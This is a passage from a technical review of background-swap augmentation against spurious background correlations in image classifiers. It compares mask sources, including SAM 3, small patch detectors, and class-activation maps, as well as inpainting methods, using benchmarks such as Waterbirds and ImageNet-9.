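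The size term mainly rules out very large masks. A mask that covers the whole image loses 4.6 points, while a tiny one loses about 0.2. The mask of an object that fills half the image loses 1.0, but this matters little because the score only compares masks for the same photograph.

One weakness is that the six classifiers were trained on the original ImageNet photographs, so they probably rely on backgrounds themselves. They may recognise a cut-out partly by the grass around it, which would favour masks that are too large. The size term works against this, but it doesn't distinguish a mask of a large horse from an equally large mask of a small horse and the meadow around it.

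The last step discards backgrounds in which infilling covers at least 80% of the image, which removes about 10% of all backgrounds. Many of these come from masks that cover almost the whole photograph, which Nauen and colleagues think are mostly failures of Grounded SAM. Most classes (95%) keep at least 70% of their backgrounds, but the odometer class keeps only 30%. The filter applies to backgrounds only, so a cut-out that contains most of its old scene can still end up in a composite.

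### Checking the masks against ImageNet boxes

Nauen and colleagues compared their masks with the hand-annotated boxes in the ImageNet validation set. On average, 91.0% of a mask's area was inside the annotated boxes. When they drew a box around each mask, the area it shared with the annotated box was 76.1% of the total area the two boxes covered.

These figures show that the masks are usually in the right place and about the right size. They are weak evidence that the outlines are accurate, since a mask that filled the annotated box would score 100% on both measures. A mask could also miss part of a horse's body and still lie entirely inside the box.

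ForAug tries to cut out all objects of the same class in an image together, but the masks are less complete when there are several. The masks overlapped 98.2% of the annotated boxes in images with one object, 74.2% with three and 66.8% with four. The test was lenient, because an overlap of 5% was enough for a box to count.

Any object the mask misses stays in the background and may later appear behind an object of another class. Nauen and colleagues expect the missed objects to be inconspicuous, and their score penalises backgrounds in which the classifiers still recognise the class.

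Some objects are hard to cut out because they are parts of larger things. The mask for a busby (a tall fur hat) or a bell cote (a small structure that holds a church's bells) often covers the larger object as well. Pasting the cutout onto a new background then keeps the hat with its wearer, so the classifier can still associate the two.

### AutoBackSwap's small detector

Roder and Schweighofer's AutoBackSwap trains a detector on images from the task itself. The detector divides each image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and estimates the probability that each patch belongs to the foreground. For Waterbirds, one annotator marked the patches that contained part of the bird in 287 images, about 6% of the training set. This took just over four hours, or about 50 seconds per image. The detector then produced masks for the full training set.

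Roder and Schweighofer used four-fifths of the labelled images for training and the rest to choose settings such as the learning rate. They also flipped, rotated and shifted the images to get more variety from so few examples.

For their other two datasets, which contain generated pictures of dogs and vehicles, they imitated a human annotator by reducing SAM 3's masks to the same coarse grid for 400 images per dataset. Waterbirds is therefore the only one of the three datasets that tests the detector with real hand labels.

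Applying two thresholds to the detector's probabilities gives two masks. The mask for the cut-out uses the higher threshold, so that little of the old background comes along with the object. The mask for the hole uses the lower threshold, because an inpainting model may paint the bird back in if part of a wing is left behind. For example, with thresholds of 0.7 and 0.3, a patch with a probability of 0.5 would appear in neither the cut-out nor the background.

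Roder and Schweighofer chose the thresholds by looking at random examples. On Waterbirds, an automatic rule that aimed for fixed error rates on the held-out labels gave similar thresholds and almost the same final accuracy.

The size of the grid affects the precision of the masks and the labelling effort. In a 4 by 4 grid, each patch covers a sixteenth of the image, so a cut-out bird would include a lot of its old background. A 32 by 32 grid has 1,024 patches, which take longer to label and are harder for the detector to learn.

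Roder and Schweighofer varied the grid size and the number of labelled images on a version of Waterbirds with no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. Grids of 4 by 4 and 8 by 8 clearly lowered worst-group accuracy, regardless of how many images were labelled. Grids finer than 16 by 16 helped slightly, but only with enough labelled images.

More precise masks could still improve the results a little. On the vehicle images, worst-group accuracy was 87.2% with the detector's masks and 90.1% with pixel-level masks. The difference is uncertain because there were only three training runs for each type of mask, with a spread of about two points between runs.

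### Masks that are too small or too large

Both teams made their masks worse on purpose. Nauen and colleagues shrank or enlarged the TinyImageNet masks by fixed percentages of the object's area, then trained only on the composites. Accuracy stayed about the same as the masks grew but fell quickly as they shrank.

Roder and Schweighofer made three versions of the detector's labels from the pixel-level masks that come with Waterbirds. In the normal version, a patch counted as foreground if the bird covered at least 25% of it, which was close to what their annotator had done. The large version required only a single pixel of bird, and the small version required the bird to cover the whole patch. The large masks lowered worst-group accuracy only slightly, while the small ones substantially lowered worst-group and average accuracy.

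The size of the error doesn't seem to explain the difference. A square object five patches wide and half a patch out of line with the grid has an area of 25 patches, completely fills 16 and touches 36. The small mask would be 36% too small and the large one 44% too large, so the large mask does less harm despite its larger error.

Which pixels the mask gets wrong matters more. A mask that is too large keeps the whole object and adds a strip of its old background. A cut-out duck may include a little water, but the rest of the new background still has no link to the label. The hole left by the cut-out is also larger than necessary, but this only removes some scenery.

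A mask that is too small removes parts of the object, often the ones that identify it. A bird's bill, legs and tail are thin and may never fill a whole patch, so the strictest rule would almost always cut them off. These parts can then remain in the background image and appear behind birds of either class. Webbed feet would appear about equally often with both labels, and a network trained on such composites could learn to ignore a feature it should use.

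The two experiments don't give equally strong evidence that large masks are safe. Nauen and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary photographs, where a leftover strip of the old background could let the classifier keep relying partly on backgrounds without lowering its accuracy. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is more sensitive to this problem, and large masks lowered it slightly. So it makes sense to include uncertain pixels at the edge of the object, but not to cut out the whole bounding box.

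### When SAM 3 is a poor choice

For everyday objects, using SAM 3 is usually easier than training a detector. It failed to find the dog in fewer than 0.1% of the generated dog pictures that Roder and Schweighofer used. They expect it to do worse on industrial and scientific images that look very different from its training data.

Carion and colleagues report the same limitation. SAM 3 has trouble with specialised concepts it hasn't learned, such as aircraft types and medical terms, especially in unusual images such as thermal ones. A broader prompt can help when the concept is unfamiliar. Carion and colleagues labelled unfamiliar foods by prompting SAM 3 with more general food names, much as ForAug moves from "sorrel" to "horse".

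To cut out the birds in Waterbirds, the broader prompt "bird" would be safer than "waterbird". Roder and Schweighofer prompted SAM 3 with the names of the two classes and took the class with the larger mask as its answer, which was right for 64.1% of the images overall and 38.0% in the worst group. SAM 3 doesn't need to identify the type of bird, since the dataset's labels already give it.

Broader prompts don't help when the images are unfamiliar. *GeoNLI* (2026), which describes a system for answering questions about satellite images, warns that SAM 3 can do worse on these images than models built for them. *Eye image segmentation using visual and concept prompts* (2026) found no benefit from SAM 3's text prompts on pictures of eyes. The older SAM 2, prompted with visual cues instead of words, was the better choice overall, although SAM 3 was more accurate on the white of the eye.

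Industrial parts have caused problems for the original SAM too. *Evaluating Large and Lightweight Vision Models for Irregular Component Segmentation* (2026), a study of electronic waste, lists low contrast, overlapping edges and unusual shapes as conditions that can make SAM's masks worse.

SAM 3 accepts only simple noun phrases with one or two attributes, so it is poorly suited to objects that are hard to name or that differ from similar objects nearby only in position.

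A small number of labelled examples can make up for some of this. Carion and colleagues measured how well SAM 3 placed boxes around objects in RF100-VL, a collection that includes many specialised kinds of images. It scored 15.2 without extra training and 36.5 after training on ten examples per class. Someone with a few hundred labelled images could therefore fine-tune SAM 3 instead of training a separate detector.

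Roder and Schweighofer also object to the computation needed to run SAM 3, which is about 30 times as large as their detector. This objection is weaker for small datasets, because each training image needs a mask only once. Carion and colleagues report that SAM 3 takes 30 milliseconds per image on a high-end GPU, so masking the whole Waterbirds training set would take less than three minutes.

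## Finding the object from class-activation maps, without mask labels

A classifier trained only on image labels holds some information about where objects are, because some regions of an image raise the score for the correct class more than others. A class-activation map shows these regions, and applying a threshold to the map gives a mask without anyone outlining objects or running a segmentation model. But the map comes from the same kind of classifier that background swaps are meant to correct, so in a photo of a cow it may mark the pasture instead of the animal.

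### How to compute a class-activation map

A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 ends by dividing the image into a coarse grid, usually 7 by 7 cells, and computing about two thousand numbers for each cell. Each number belongs to a channel, which responds to a particular kind of pattern. The network averages every channel over the grid, a step called global average pooling, and then takes a weighted sum of the averages. Apart from a constant, the score for one class is

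z = Σₖ wₖ · (1/HW) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j),

where H and W are the height and width of the grid, Aₖ(i, j) is the value of channel k in one cell, and wₖ is the channel's weight for that class. Adding up the channels first gives one number per cell:

M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j).

This is the original class-activation map, or CAM. The class score is the average of M over the grid, so M(i, j) shows how much cell (i, j) contributes.

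The formula works only for networks that end in pooling and a single layer of weights. Grad-CAM extends it to other networks by measuring how strongly the score reacts to each channel. Mo, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation*, build on this version:

αₖ = (1/HW) Σᵢⱼ ∂z/∂Aₖ(i, j),

map(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j)),

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. They then rescale the map so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. In a network that ends in pooling and one layer of weights, every derivative equals wₖ/HW, so Grad-CAM and CAM give the same map except for a constant factor and the negative values.

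Rescaling a class-activation map can hide how much the classifier relies on the background. Suppose a grid of four cells has a duck in one cell and water in the other three. A feather channel has the value 4 in the duck's cell and 0 elsewhere, and a water channel has the value 0 in the duck's cell and 2 elsewhere. If their weights for "waterbird" are 1 and 0.5, the map is 4 at the duck and 1 in each water cell. The water supplies 3 of the 7 points, or 43% of the score. After rescaling, the map is 1 at the duck and 0 everywhere else, so it would make a perfect mask even though the classifier relies heavily on the water.

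### From a heat map to a mask

The next step is to enlarge the map to the size of the image and mark every pixel or patch above a threshold. In *BackMix*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025) mark the highest 25% of pixels in every image. In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) set each image's threshold at the map's mean plus two standard deviations. They found that adding one standard deviation marked a large part of the picture and adding three marked very little.

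Another option is to apply a fixed threshold to the class-activation map. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2023) compared masks made this way with those of a segmentation model on ImageNet photographs. The overlap in the table is the area the two masks share, divided by the total area they cover.

| Threshold | Share of image marked | Share of object marked | Overlap |
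|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6% | 17% | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 33% | 0.28 |
| 0.3 | 39% | 65% | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 80% | 0.48 |

Thresholding the class-activation map at 0.5 gives a mask that misses two-thirds of the object. At 0.2, the mask misses only a fifth but covers more than half of the image. These masks are much rougher than a segmentation model's, partly because the map highlights the parts that best distinguish the class, such as a bird's head, rather than the whole object. A low threshold is safer for cutting out objects, because masks that are too small do more harm than masks that are too large.

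Mo and colleagues repeat the mapping to cover more of the object. They dim the regions that the first map marks, compute a new map from the dimmed image and keep the higher of the two values at each location. Because the object's most distinctive parts are dimmed, the later maps show its other parts, along with other objects in the same picture.

### When the map marks the background

A lower threshold doesn't help if the map marks the wrong thing. Suppose a network recognises cows entirely by the pasture. Its map marks the pasture, so the "cut-out" is a piece of pasture with the label "cow", and the cow disappears with the rest of the image. The composite might show a camel in that pasture, still with the label "cow". Training on such images would strengthen the shortcut they were supposed to remove.

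In practice, class-activation maps can spread from the object onto the background. In *Learning to Detour*, Kwon, Lee and colleagues describe this problem in PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs in which more than 20% of the sheep pictures show a grass landscape. When a classifier is trained on such data, its map for sheep can also cover grass, and its map for aeroplanes can also cover sky. In one example, the map for an aeroplane included its contrail.

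The map alone doesn't show whether it has marked the object, so a method needs either outside information or training that tolerates mistakes.

### How Decompose-and-Compose builds its composites

Decompose-and-Compose, the method of Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues, uses the class-activation map to split each image into two parts, and only later identifies which part is the object. It starts with an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 and selects the images with the lowest loss from each training batch (60% of the batch for Waterbirds). The network classifies these images confidently and correctly, so whatever the map highlights, object or scene, probably predicts the right label.

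The method then looks for the smallest part of the image that still supports the prediction. It ranks the pixels by their score in a Grad-CAM variant, hides the lowest-scoring 20%, then 40%, and so on, and measures the loss each time. The loss hardly changes at first, then rises sharply once the hidden area reaches the part the network relies on. The best place to stop is the bend, or elbow, just before this rise.

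The Kneedle algorithm finds the elbow. It rescales both axes to run from 0 to 1, draws a straight line between the first and last points, and picks the point farthest from the line. The losses below are invented.

| Pixels hidden | Loss | Rescaled share hidden | Rescaled loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
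| 60% | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| 80% | 1.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The largest difference is at 60%, so the mask keeps the top 40% of the pixels. Because the steps are so wide, no mask can cover less than a fifth of the image. The mask of a small bird therefore includes a good deal of the original background.

Next, the method pairs each selected image xᵢ with a selected image xⱼ from another class. If mᵢ and mⱼ are their masks, the composite is

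mᵢ ⊙ xᵢ + (1 − mᵢ) ⊙ (1 − mⱼ) ⊙ xⱼ + (1 − mᵢ) ⊙ mⱼ ⊙ b,

where b is the average colour of the batch. The first term keeps the marked part of xᵢ, and the second fills the surroundings with the unmarked part of xⱼ. The third paints over any place where the marked part of xⱼ would still show. The composite has the label of xᵢ.

Finally, Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues retrain only the network's last layer, the weights wₖ. They follow an earlier method, DFR, whose creators argued that ordinary training already produces features that describe the object, and that the main problem is how the last layer weights them. The maps come from the network before this retraining, so the method computes each mask only once, in advance. Retraining on Waterbirds took 19 minutes on one GPU.

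The loss for this step is the average loss on the original images plus α times the average loss on the composites. For Waterbirds, α was 10, which gives the composites about 91% of the total weight, so their reversed link between bird and background outweighs the original one. The retrained network still did well on all four combinations of bird and background. This may be because the coarse masks include some of the original background with the bird, so many composites contain both kinds of background.

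### Bird or background, digit or truck

Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues also measured what the maps highlight after ordinary training. In Waterbirds, pixels on the bird had a higher average score than background pixels. In the Dominoes dataset, each image joins a small photo of a car or truck to a handwritten 0 or 1. The photo determines the label, and the digit matches the label 90% of the time. Here the digit had a higher average score than the photo. In both datasets, the difference grew as the loss fell.

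They attribute this to how easily a network can predict the label from each part across the whole dataset. Telling a 0 from a 1 is easier than telling a car from a truck. The strength of the correlation can't be the whole explanation, because it is higher in Waterbirds (95%) than in Dominoes.

The network could still have used the background despite the Waterbirds result. If a bird fills a fifth of the image and its pixels score twice as high as the others, the background supplies two-thirds of the total score. The same network classified only 70.8% of its worst group correctly.

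The highlighted part is sometimes the object and sometimes the shortcut, so Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues train the last layer twice, once with the masks as they are and once with every mask inverted. They keep the version with the higher worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, original masks | Worst-group accuracy, inverted masks |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.4 | 22.6 |
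| MetaShift | 79.0 | 45.0 |
| Dominoes | 19.6 | 89.2 |
| CelebA | 84.6 | 83.9 |

Based on these figures, wrongly choosing the inverted masks would lead the Waterbirds network to misclassify more than three-quarters of the images in its worst group.

Choosing the masks requires validation images with group labels, which identify the kind of background or other misleading feature in each image. Decompose-and-Compose avoids mask labels and group labels in training, but somebody still has to know what the shortcut might be and label examples of it for validation. A few dozen examples per group would probably be enough to choose the masks on the first three datasets, because the differences are so large. However, Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues also used the validation labels to choose α and the share of low-loss images.

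### Worst-group results

The version of MetaShift used in these tests contains images of cats and dogs with furniture and other objects, and the backgrounds in its test images don't appear in training. CelebA contains portraits of celebrities, and the task is to classify whether the person is blond. Few of the men are blond, so a network can use gender as a shortcut.

The table compares Decompose-and-Compose with three other methods. JTT gives extra weight to the images that a first network misclassifies. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, minimises the loss on the worst group. DFR retrains the last layer on data with groups of equal size.

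| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | MetaShift | Dominoes | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 70.8 | 61.3 | 72.8 | 41.7 |
| JTT | Validation | 86.7 | 64.6 | – | 81.1 |
| Decompose-and-Compose | Validation | 92.3 | 78.3 | 89.2 | 81.9 |
| DFR | Training on labelled validation images | 92.3 | 72.8 | 90.0 | 88.3 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4 | 66.0 | – | 88.9 |

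On Waterbirds and Dominoes, Decompose-and-Compose does about as well as DFR, which trains on group labels, and it does better than DFR on MetaShift. This is strong evidence that rough masks can be enough when the shortcut is a separate part of the image.

CelebA doesn't meet that condition, because the hair itself has features that correlate with its colour. According to the dataset's annotations, 46% of the blond people have wavy hair, compared with 29% of the others, and only 0.6% of the blond people are bald or wear a hat, compared with 8% of the others. A composite that keeps the hair keeps these features too. The masks also cover only part of the hair, which may be why the original and inverted masks did almost equally well. The lack of group labels in training doesn't fully explain the lower score, because Correct-n-Contrast, which also uses them only for validation, reached 88.8%.

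Selecting low-loss images also matters on CelebA. A simpler version that used every correctly classified image reached only 76.1% there, but was within about two points of the full method on the other three datasets.

### MaskTune hides what the map highlights

MaskTune, a method from Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, first trains a network in the ordinary way. It then hides the part of every training image that the map highlights, without trying to find out what that part shows, and trains for one more epoch (one pass through the data) with the original labels. The network then has to find other evidence for the same label. The learning rate is low and the extra training is short because the network otherwise forgets what it learned before.

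MaskTune hides the region that the class-activation map highlights, which removes a shortcut only if that region is spurious. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues say that MaskTune assumes it is, and call this the method's main flaw. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues say more cautiously that the method hides the first clues "whether they are spurious or not", so that the network learns to use more of them. But if the map marks the bird, hiding the bird completely and keeping the label "waterbird" would teach the network to use the lake to recognise waterbirds.

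MaskTune suits shortcuts that are small and separate from the object. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten digits from 0 to 4 apart from those from 5 to 9, with a blue square in the corner of 99% of the first group and 1% of the second. On test images with the square on the wrong group, MaskTune did much better than both ordinary training and training with randomly hidden regions.

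The Waterbirds evidence for MaskTune is weaker than it looks in later comparisons. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues corrected the dataset by removing images with a second bird in the background and fixing wrong species labels. On the corrected version, worst-group accuracy was 80.8% with ordinary training and 86.4% with MaskTune, a gain of 5.6 points. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues list the same 86.4% next to their own baseline of 70.8%, which makes the gain look almost three times as large.

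On Dominoes, Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 65.8% for MaskTune and 72.8% for ordinary training. This is puzzling because the map marks the spurious digit, so hiding it should help. The threshold may hide too little of the digit, since part of a 0 or a 1 can be enough to recognise it.

On ImageNet-9, MaskTune scored 91.1% on Mixed-Same and 78.6% on Mixed-Rand, a background gap of 12.5 points. The gap for the ordinary ResNet-50 is about 14 points, so most of the reliance on backgrounds remained.

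### Maps of wrong predictions

Wrong predictions are better for finding the misleading part of an image. If a network classifies a dog on a bed as a cat, the map for "cat" shows what led to that prediction, which is more likely to be the bed than the dog. Li, Nie and colleagues (2024) use this idea to create new training images in *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations*. They collect training images that an ordinary network misclassifies, group similar ones and take a sample from each group. They then keep the highlighted region and use Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to repaint the rest with the true label as the prompt.

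This reverses a background swap by keeping the old background and adding a new object. The additional images show dogs on beds, a combination that is rare in the original data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 62.2% to 75.3% on MetaShift and from 68.8% to 77.9% on Waterbirds.

Only about half of this gain comes from the maps. When Li and colleagues let the generator redraw the sampled images without a mask, worst-group accuracy was already 68.8% on MetaShift and 73.5% on Waterbirds. The map can also introduce a new error. If the network mistakes a dog for a cat because of its pointed ears, the method would keep the ears as if they were background. The method also needs wrong predictions to work with, and a network that fits its training data perfectly makes none on that data.

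### Training without a label for the edited image

Using edited images without labels avoids the wrong labels that bad masks can cause. Xiao, Tang and colleagues use this approach with CLIP, which learned from varied images and text and so relies less on the peculiarities of one dataset. Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet raised one CLIP model's accuracy there from 63.4% to 75.9%, but lowered its average accuracy on five test sets with unusual images, such as sketches or objects in new surroundings, from 48.7% to 44.2%.

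To prevent this loss, they hide either the highlighted patches or all the others and fill the gaps with patches from another image. The network f that they are fine-tuning must then describe the edited image in the same way as a frozen copy of the original network, f₀. The total loss is

ℓ(g(f(x)), y) + β · ‖f₀(x′) − f(x′)‖²,

where x is the unedited image, y its label, g the classification layer and x′ the edited image. The second term is an average over the features, and β is 30. Suppose the edit removes a butterfly but leaves the flower it was sitting on. The original network shouldn't see a butterfly any more, so the new one learns not to infer it from the flower.

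Hiding the object and filling the gap from one other image gave the best average on the five test sets, 53.1%. Hiding random patches instead gave 52.7%, and comparing the fine-tuned and original networks on unedited images gave 51.3%. Most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning therefore came from keeping the network close to the original. Using the class-activation map to choose what to hide added only 0.4 points over random patches.

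### Whether the maps improve during training

If training on composites makes the classifier rely less on the background, its class-activation maps should highlight the object more, and better maps should give better composites. Wang and colleagues rely on this effect in BackMix, a method for open-set recognition, which means classifying images of known classes and rejecting images of unknown ones. A classifier that relies on backgrounds may mistake an unknown animal on a familiar pasture for a cow.

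BackMix hides the 25% of pixels that score highest in a donor image's class-activation map, then pastes a square from the result into a random place in the target image. The square covers a quarter of the target, which keeps its label. The method doesn't need to locate the target's object, so a bad map can only affect what it pastes. Each image's stored map starts out uniform and moves a tenth of the way towards the network's current map at each update.

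Wang and colleagues argue that mistakes in the maps correct themselves, because pieces of background end up on images of all classes and so stop predicting any of them. This works only "as long as the real foregrounds have higher confidence". In a dataset like Dominoes, BackMix would hide the digit and could paste pieces of trucks into pictures of cars. The first maps would therefore have to be roughly right.

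BackMix was evaluated by AUROC, the probability that the classifier is more confident about a random image from a known class than about one from an unknown class. With six known and four unknown classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, BackMix raised AUROC from 67.7% to 91.3% for a plain classifier and from 90.7% to 94.2% for a stronger method. On larger ImageNet photographs, AUROC rose only from 89.9% to 91.3%. These scores measure how well the classifier rejects unknown classes, so they are indirect evidence about its reliance on the background.

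Kwon and colleagues test more directly whether class-activation maps improve, recombining features inside the network instead of pixels. Two small attention layers summarise each image as an object vector and a background vector. The network must predict the label from the object vector and no class from the background vector. After the sixth of ten training epochs, it also trains on object vectors paired with background vectors from other images.

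The average overlap between the maps and hand-drawn masks on PASCAL VOC rose from 48.3% to 52.4%. An earlier method that pastes cut-outs into other pictures reached 50.8%. Breaking the link between object and background seems to improve the maps, but not by much. Mixing features also avoids the artifacts of cutting and pasting, but the circularity remains. If grass predicts "sheep", the labels don't prevent the object vector from including grass. Kwon and colleagues concede that their method has trouble separating some attributes.

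Mo and colleagues found no benefit from a further round. Their method, ContraCAM, makes maps for networks trained without labels to give two crops of the same photograph similar descriptions and to keep different photographs apart. These networks have no class score, so ContraCAM uses a score for how well the network distinguishes an image from others in the batch. It also sets negative weights αₖ to zero, because similar objects in the other images would otherwise cancel out the object's signal. On bird photographs, this change raised the overlap with the true masks from 0.29 to 0.46.

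ContraCAM doesn't use labels, so a link between label and background can't directly bias its maps. But the maps may still highlight an unusual background, because it helps distinguish one photograph from another. ContraCAM's overlap was higher than an ordinary classifier's on flowers (0.78 against 0.63), about the same on birds and lower on ImageNet-9 (0.43 against 0.51).

Mo and colleagues use the map as a soft mask when they replace backgrounds. A pixel where the map's value is 0.6 becomes 60% original image and 40% new background. This worked better than a hard cut-out, probably because it avoids fully removing the object or fully keeping the old background where the map is uncertain. They trained a network on these images, computed new maps from it and trained again, but the second set of maps didn't improve the results further.

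### Learning which region to keep

*OFBD* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds the object without a class-activation map. It is designed for datasets in which some classes have many images and others very few. Background shortcuts affect the rare classes most, because their few photographs show only a few scenes. OFBD proposes random rectangles in each image, and a small selector network learns by reinforcement which of them to keep. The rest of the picture comes from another image. The selector receives a reward when the classifier gives the label of the kept region a higher probability than the label of the image around it.

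On an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Chen and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the region.

| Region to keep | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 52.17 |
| From the segmentation model SAM | 52.43 |
| From a class-activation map | 52.63 |
| From the learned selector | 54.19 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that keeping the most complete object isn't always best, since partial views also teach the network to recognise objects from fewer clues. The comparison measures overall accuracy on ordinary 32-by-32-pixel pictures, where a precise outline matters less than in a large photograph, so it doesn't show that better masks are useless against background shortcuts.

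They tested those shortcuts separately on an unbalanced version of ImageNet. With swapped backgrounds, accuracy rose from 31.2% to 38.2%, and with the background alone it fell from 20.2% to 18.9%. These figures are for the full method, which also gives less weight to features that seem to describe the background, so the changes can't be attributed to the selector alone. The selector's reward comes from the classifier being trained. If that classifier recognises snow foxes by the snow, selecting a rectangle of snow can earn the same reward as selecting the fox.

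## Making the new background and placing the object on it

Cutting an object out of a photograph leaves a hole that must be filled before the photograph can serve as a background for other objects. Accuracy is much lower with the easier method of leaving the original object in place and pasting the new one on top. When Nauen and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet composites made this way, it reached 43.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 68.7% when they removed the original object and filled the hole. Changing the labels didn't solve the problem. In earlier versions of the experiment, accuracy was about 31% to 32% whether the label named the pasted object, the original object or both.

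### Filling the hole

The simplest fills reuse pixels or colours from the same photograph. The most elaborate come from neural networks that paint new scenery.

| Method | What fills the hole |
|---|---|
| Tiling | Copies of a strip from outside the object's box |
| Patch shuffling | Random patches from the remaining background |
| Pixel shuffling | Random single pixels from the remaining background |
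| Average colour | The mean colour of the remaining background |
| Constant | The same grey in every image |
| Noise | A random colour with random variation from pixel to pixel |
| GAN inpainting | Scenery from a network that learned to paint realistic fills |
| Object removal | Scenery from a network that continues the surroundings across the hole |

For tiling, Xiao and colleagues find the largest horizontal or vertical strip entirely outside the object's bounding box. They cover a blank image with copies of this strip, then use the result to fill the box. The fill has the right colours and textures but visible seams.

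AOT-GAN, the inpainting model that Roder and Schweighofer use, is a generative adversarial network (GAN). One network fills holes in photographs while a second learns to tell the filled parts from real ones, and the first learns to make fills that the second can't detect.

An inpainting network fills the hole with whatever is likely to be there, which may be another object of the same class as the one removed. Xiao and colleagues chose tiling for ImageNet-9 because an inpainting model might, for example, put an insect back on a flower.

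The risk is greatest in test images, which they were making. If the background-only pictures contained painted insects, a classifier would seem to recognise insects from flowers alone. In training composites with random backgrounds, a painted insect would appear behind objects of every class. This would make the label ambiguous again by leaving a second object in the picture, though it wouldn't strengthen the link between background and label.

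ForAug, the method of Nauen and colleagues, removes the object with one of two models, LaMa or Attentive Eraser. LaMa handles large holes by using information from the whole image in each layer. Attentive Eraser uses a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in many small steps, and redirects the model's attention away from the object. ForAug's mask score also helps somewhat by favouring backgrounds without recognisable traces of the object, but if there is only one candidate mask, a background with an insect painted into it would still be used.

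Roder and Schweighofer compared AOT-GAN with every simple method in the table except tiling. AOT-GAN did best, but only by about 2 points of worst-group accuracy and 1 point of average accuracy. Patch shuffling, pixel shuffling and the average colour did about equally well. Constant grey and noise, which don't use the rest of the photograph, did worst.

The differences are probably small because the filled hole belongs to the donor image, not to the pasted object. With random pairing, a badly filled patch appears behind gulls as often as behind sparrows, so a classifier cannot use it to predict the label. But when the background comes from the object's own class, the size of the patch can reveal the class. Xiao and colleagues found some evidence of this in their background-only images, where the filled box remains recognisable. A network trained only on objects against black classified about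 23% of these images correctly, compared with 11% from guessing. They attribute this to the size of the box.

Slower inpainting doesn't clearly improve accuracy either. On TinyImageNet, replacing LaMa with Attentive Eraser raised accuracy from 66.4% to 67.5% for a tiny vision transformer (ViT-Ti) and lowered it from 72.9% to 72.4% for a small one (ViT-S). Both changes are within the variation between training runs. Nauen and colleagues processed about 5,300 images per GPU-hour with LaMa and 374 with Attentive Eraser. At those rates, all of ImageNet would take about 240 GPU-hours with LaMa and 3,400 with Attentive Eraser.

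Neither model copes well when the hole covers most of the picture. LaMa then tends to produce smooth surfaces and Attentive Eraser repetitive textures.

So removing the donor's object matters far more than how realistic the fill looks. This helps with specialised images, such as microscope pictures, which may have no suitable inpainting model.

### Counterfactual Generative Networks

Instead of repairing photographs, a generative model can produce the whole background, or even the whole composite. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, built a generator with separate networks for an object's shape, its texture and the background. Each network receives a class label and some random numbers. The shape network produces a mask m, the texture network an image f filled with the object's surface, and the background network a scene b without the object. A fixed formula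 combines them:

m ⊙ f + (1 − m) ⊙ b.

This is the usual formula for a composite, except that every part of it is synthetic.

The three networks start as copies of BigGAN, which generates pictures of ImageNet classes. During training, they receive the same label and random numbers as an unmodified BigGAN, and the combined picture has to match BigGAN's. Further losses give each network its own job:

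- **Shape.** A ready-made segmentation network for conspicuous objects turns the output into a mask. The losses push the mask's values towards 0 or 1 and stop it from covering everything or nothing.
- **Texture.** The training procedure takes patches from the area where the mask is strongest, arranges them in a grid and makes the texture image resemble that grid. The scenery gradually turns into fur or feathers.
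- **Background.** The loss penalises anything that the segmentation network finds conspicuous, so the object shrinks and finally disappears.

After training, each network can receive a different label. With 1,000 classes, this gives a billion combinations, such as a rabbit with the texture of cabbage in a valley. An ordinary background swap doesn't change the object itself, but this generator can also break the link between an object's class and its texture.

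Sauer and Geiger tested this on handwritten digits with textured backgrounds. The textures of the digit and the background both matched the digit's value in the training images but were random in the test images. An ordinary classifier got 10.1% right, which is no better than guessing. Adding recombined images from the generator raised this to 85.7%. Adding generated images without recombination gave only 10.4%, so the gain came from the new combinations, not the extra data.

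For ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-50 on equal numbers of real and generated images. The network had three outputs, one for each part's label, and they averaged these to get the final prediction. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.1% to 74.0%. The next table gives their results on ImageNet-9.

| Training data | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
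| ImageNet | 95.6 | 86.2 | 78.9 | 7.3 |
| ImageNet and generated images | 94.2 | 83.4 | 80.1 | 3.3 |
| Mixed-Rand composites only | 73.3 | 71.5 | 71.3 | 0.2 |

Training on the generated images cut the gap between accuracy on matching and random backgrounds by 4.0 points, which is more than half. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points on matching backgrounds and rose by 1.2 points on random ones. Training on composites of real objects and backgrounds almost closed the gap but lowered accuracy much more. Sauer and Geiger think this larger drop may be due to the smaller training set.

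Sauer and Geiger partly blame the remaining gap on the difference between generated and real images. The generator also makes recognisable mistakes. The texture image for a small bird high in the sky still shows a lot of sky, and a background may keep part of the removed object, such as a dog's snout. They don't consider the snout a problem because the new object covers it, but a method that pastes objects at random positions could leave it visible.

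### Backgrounds from text prompts

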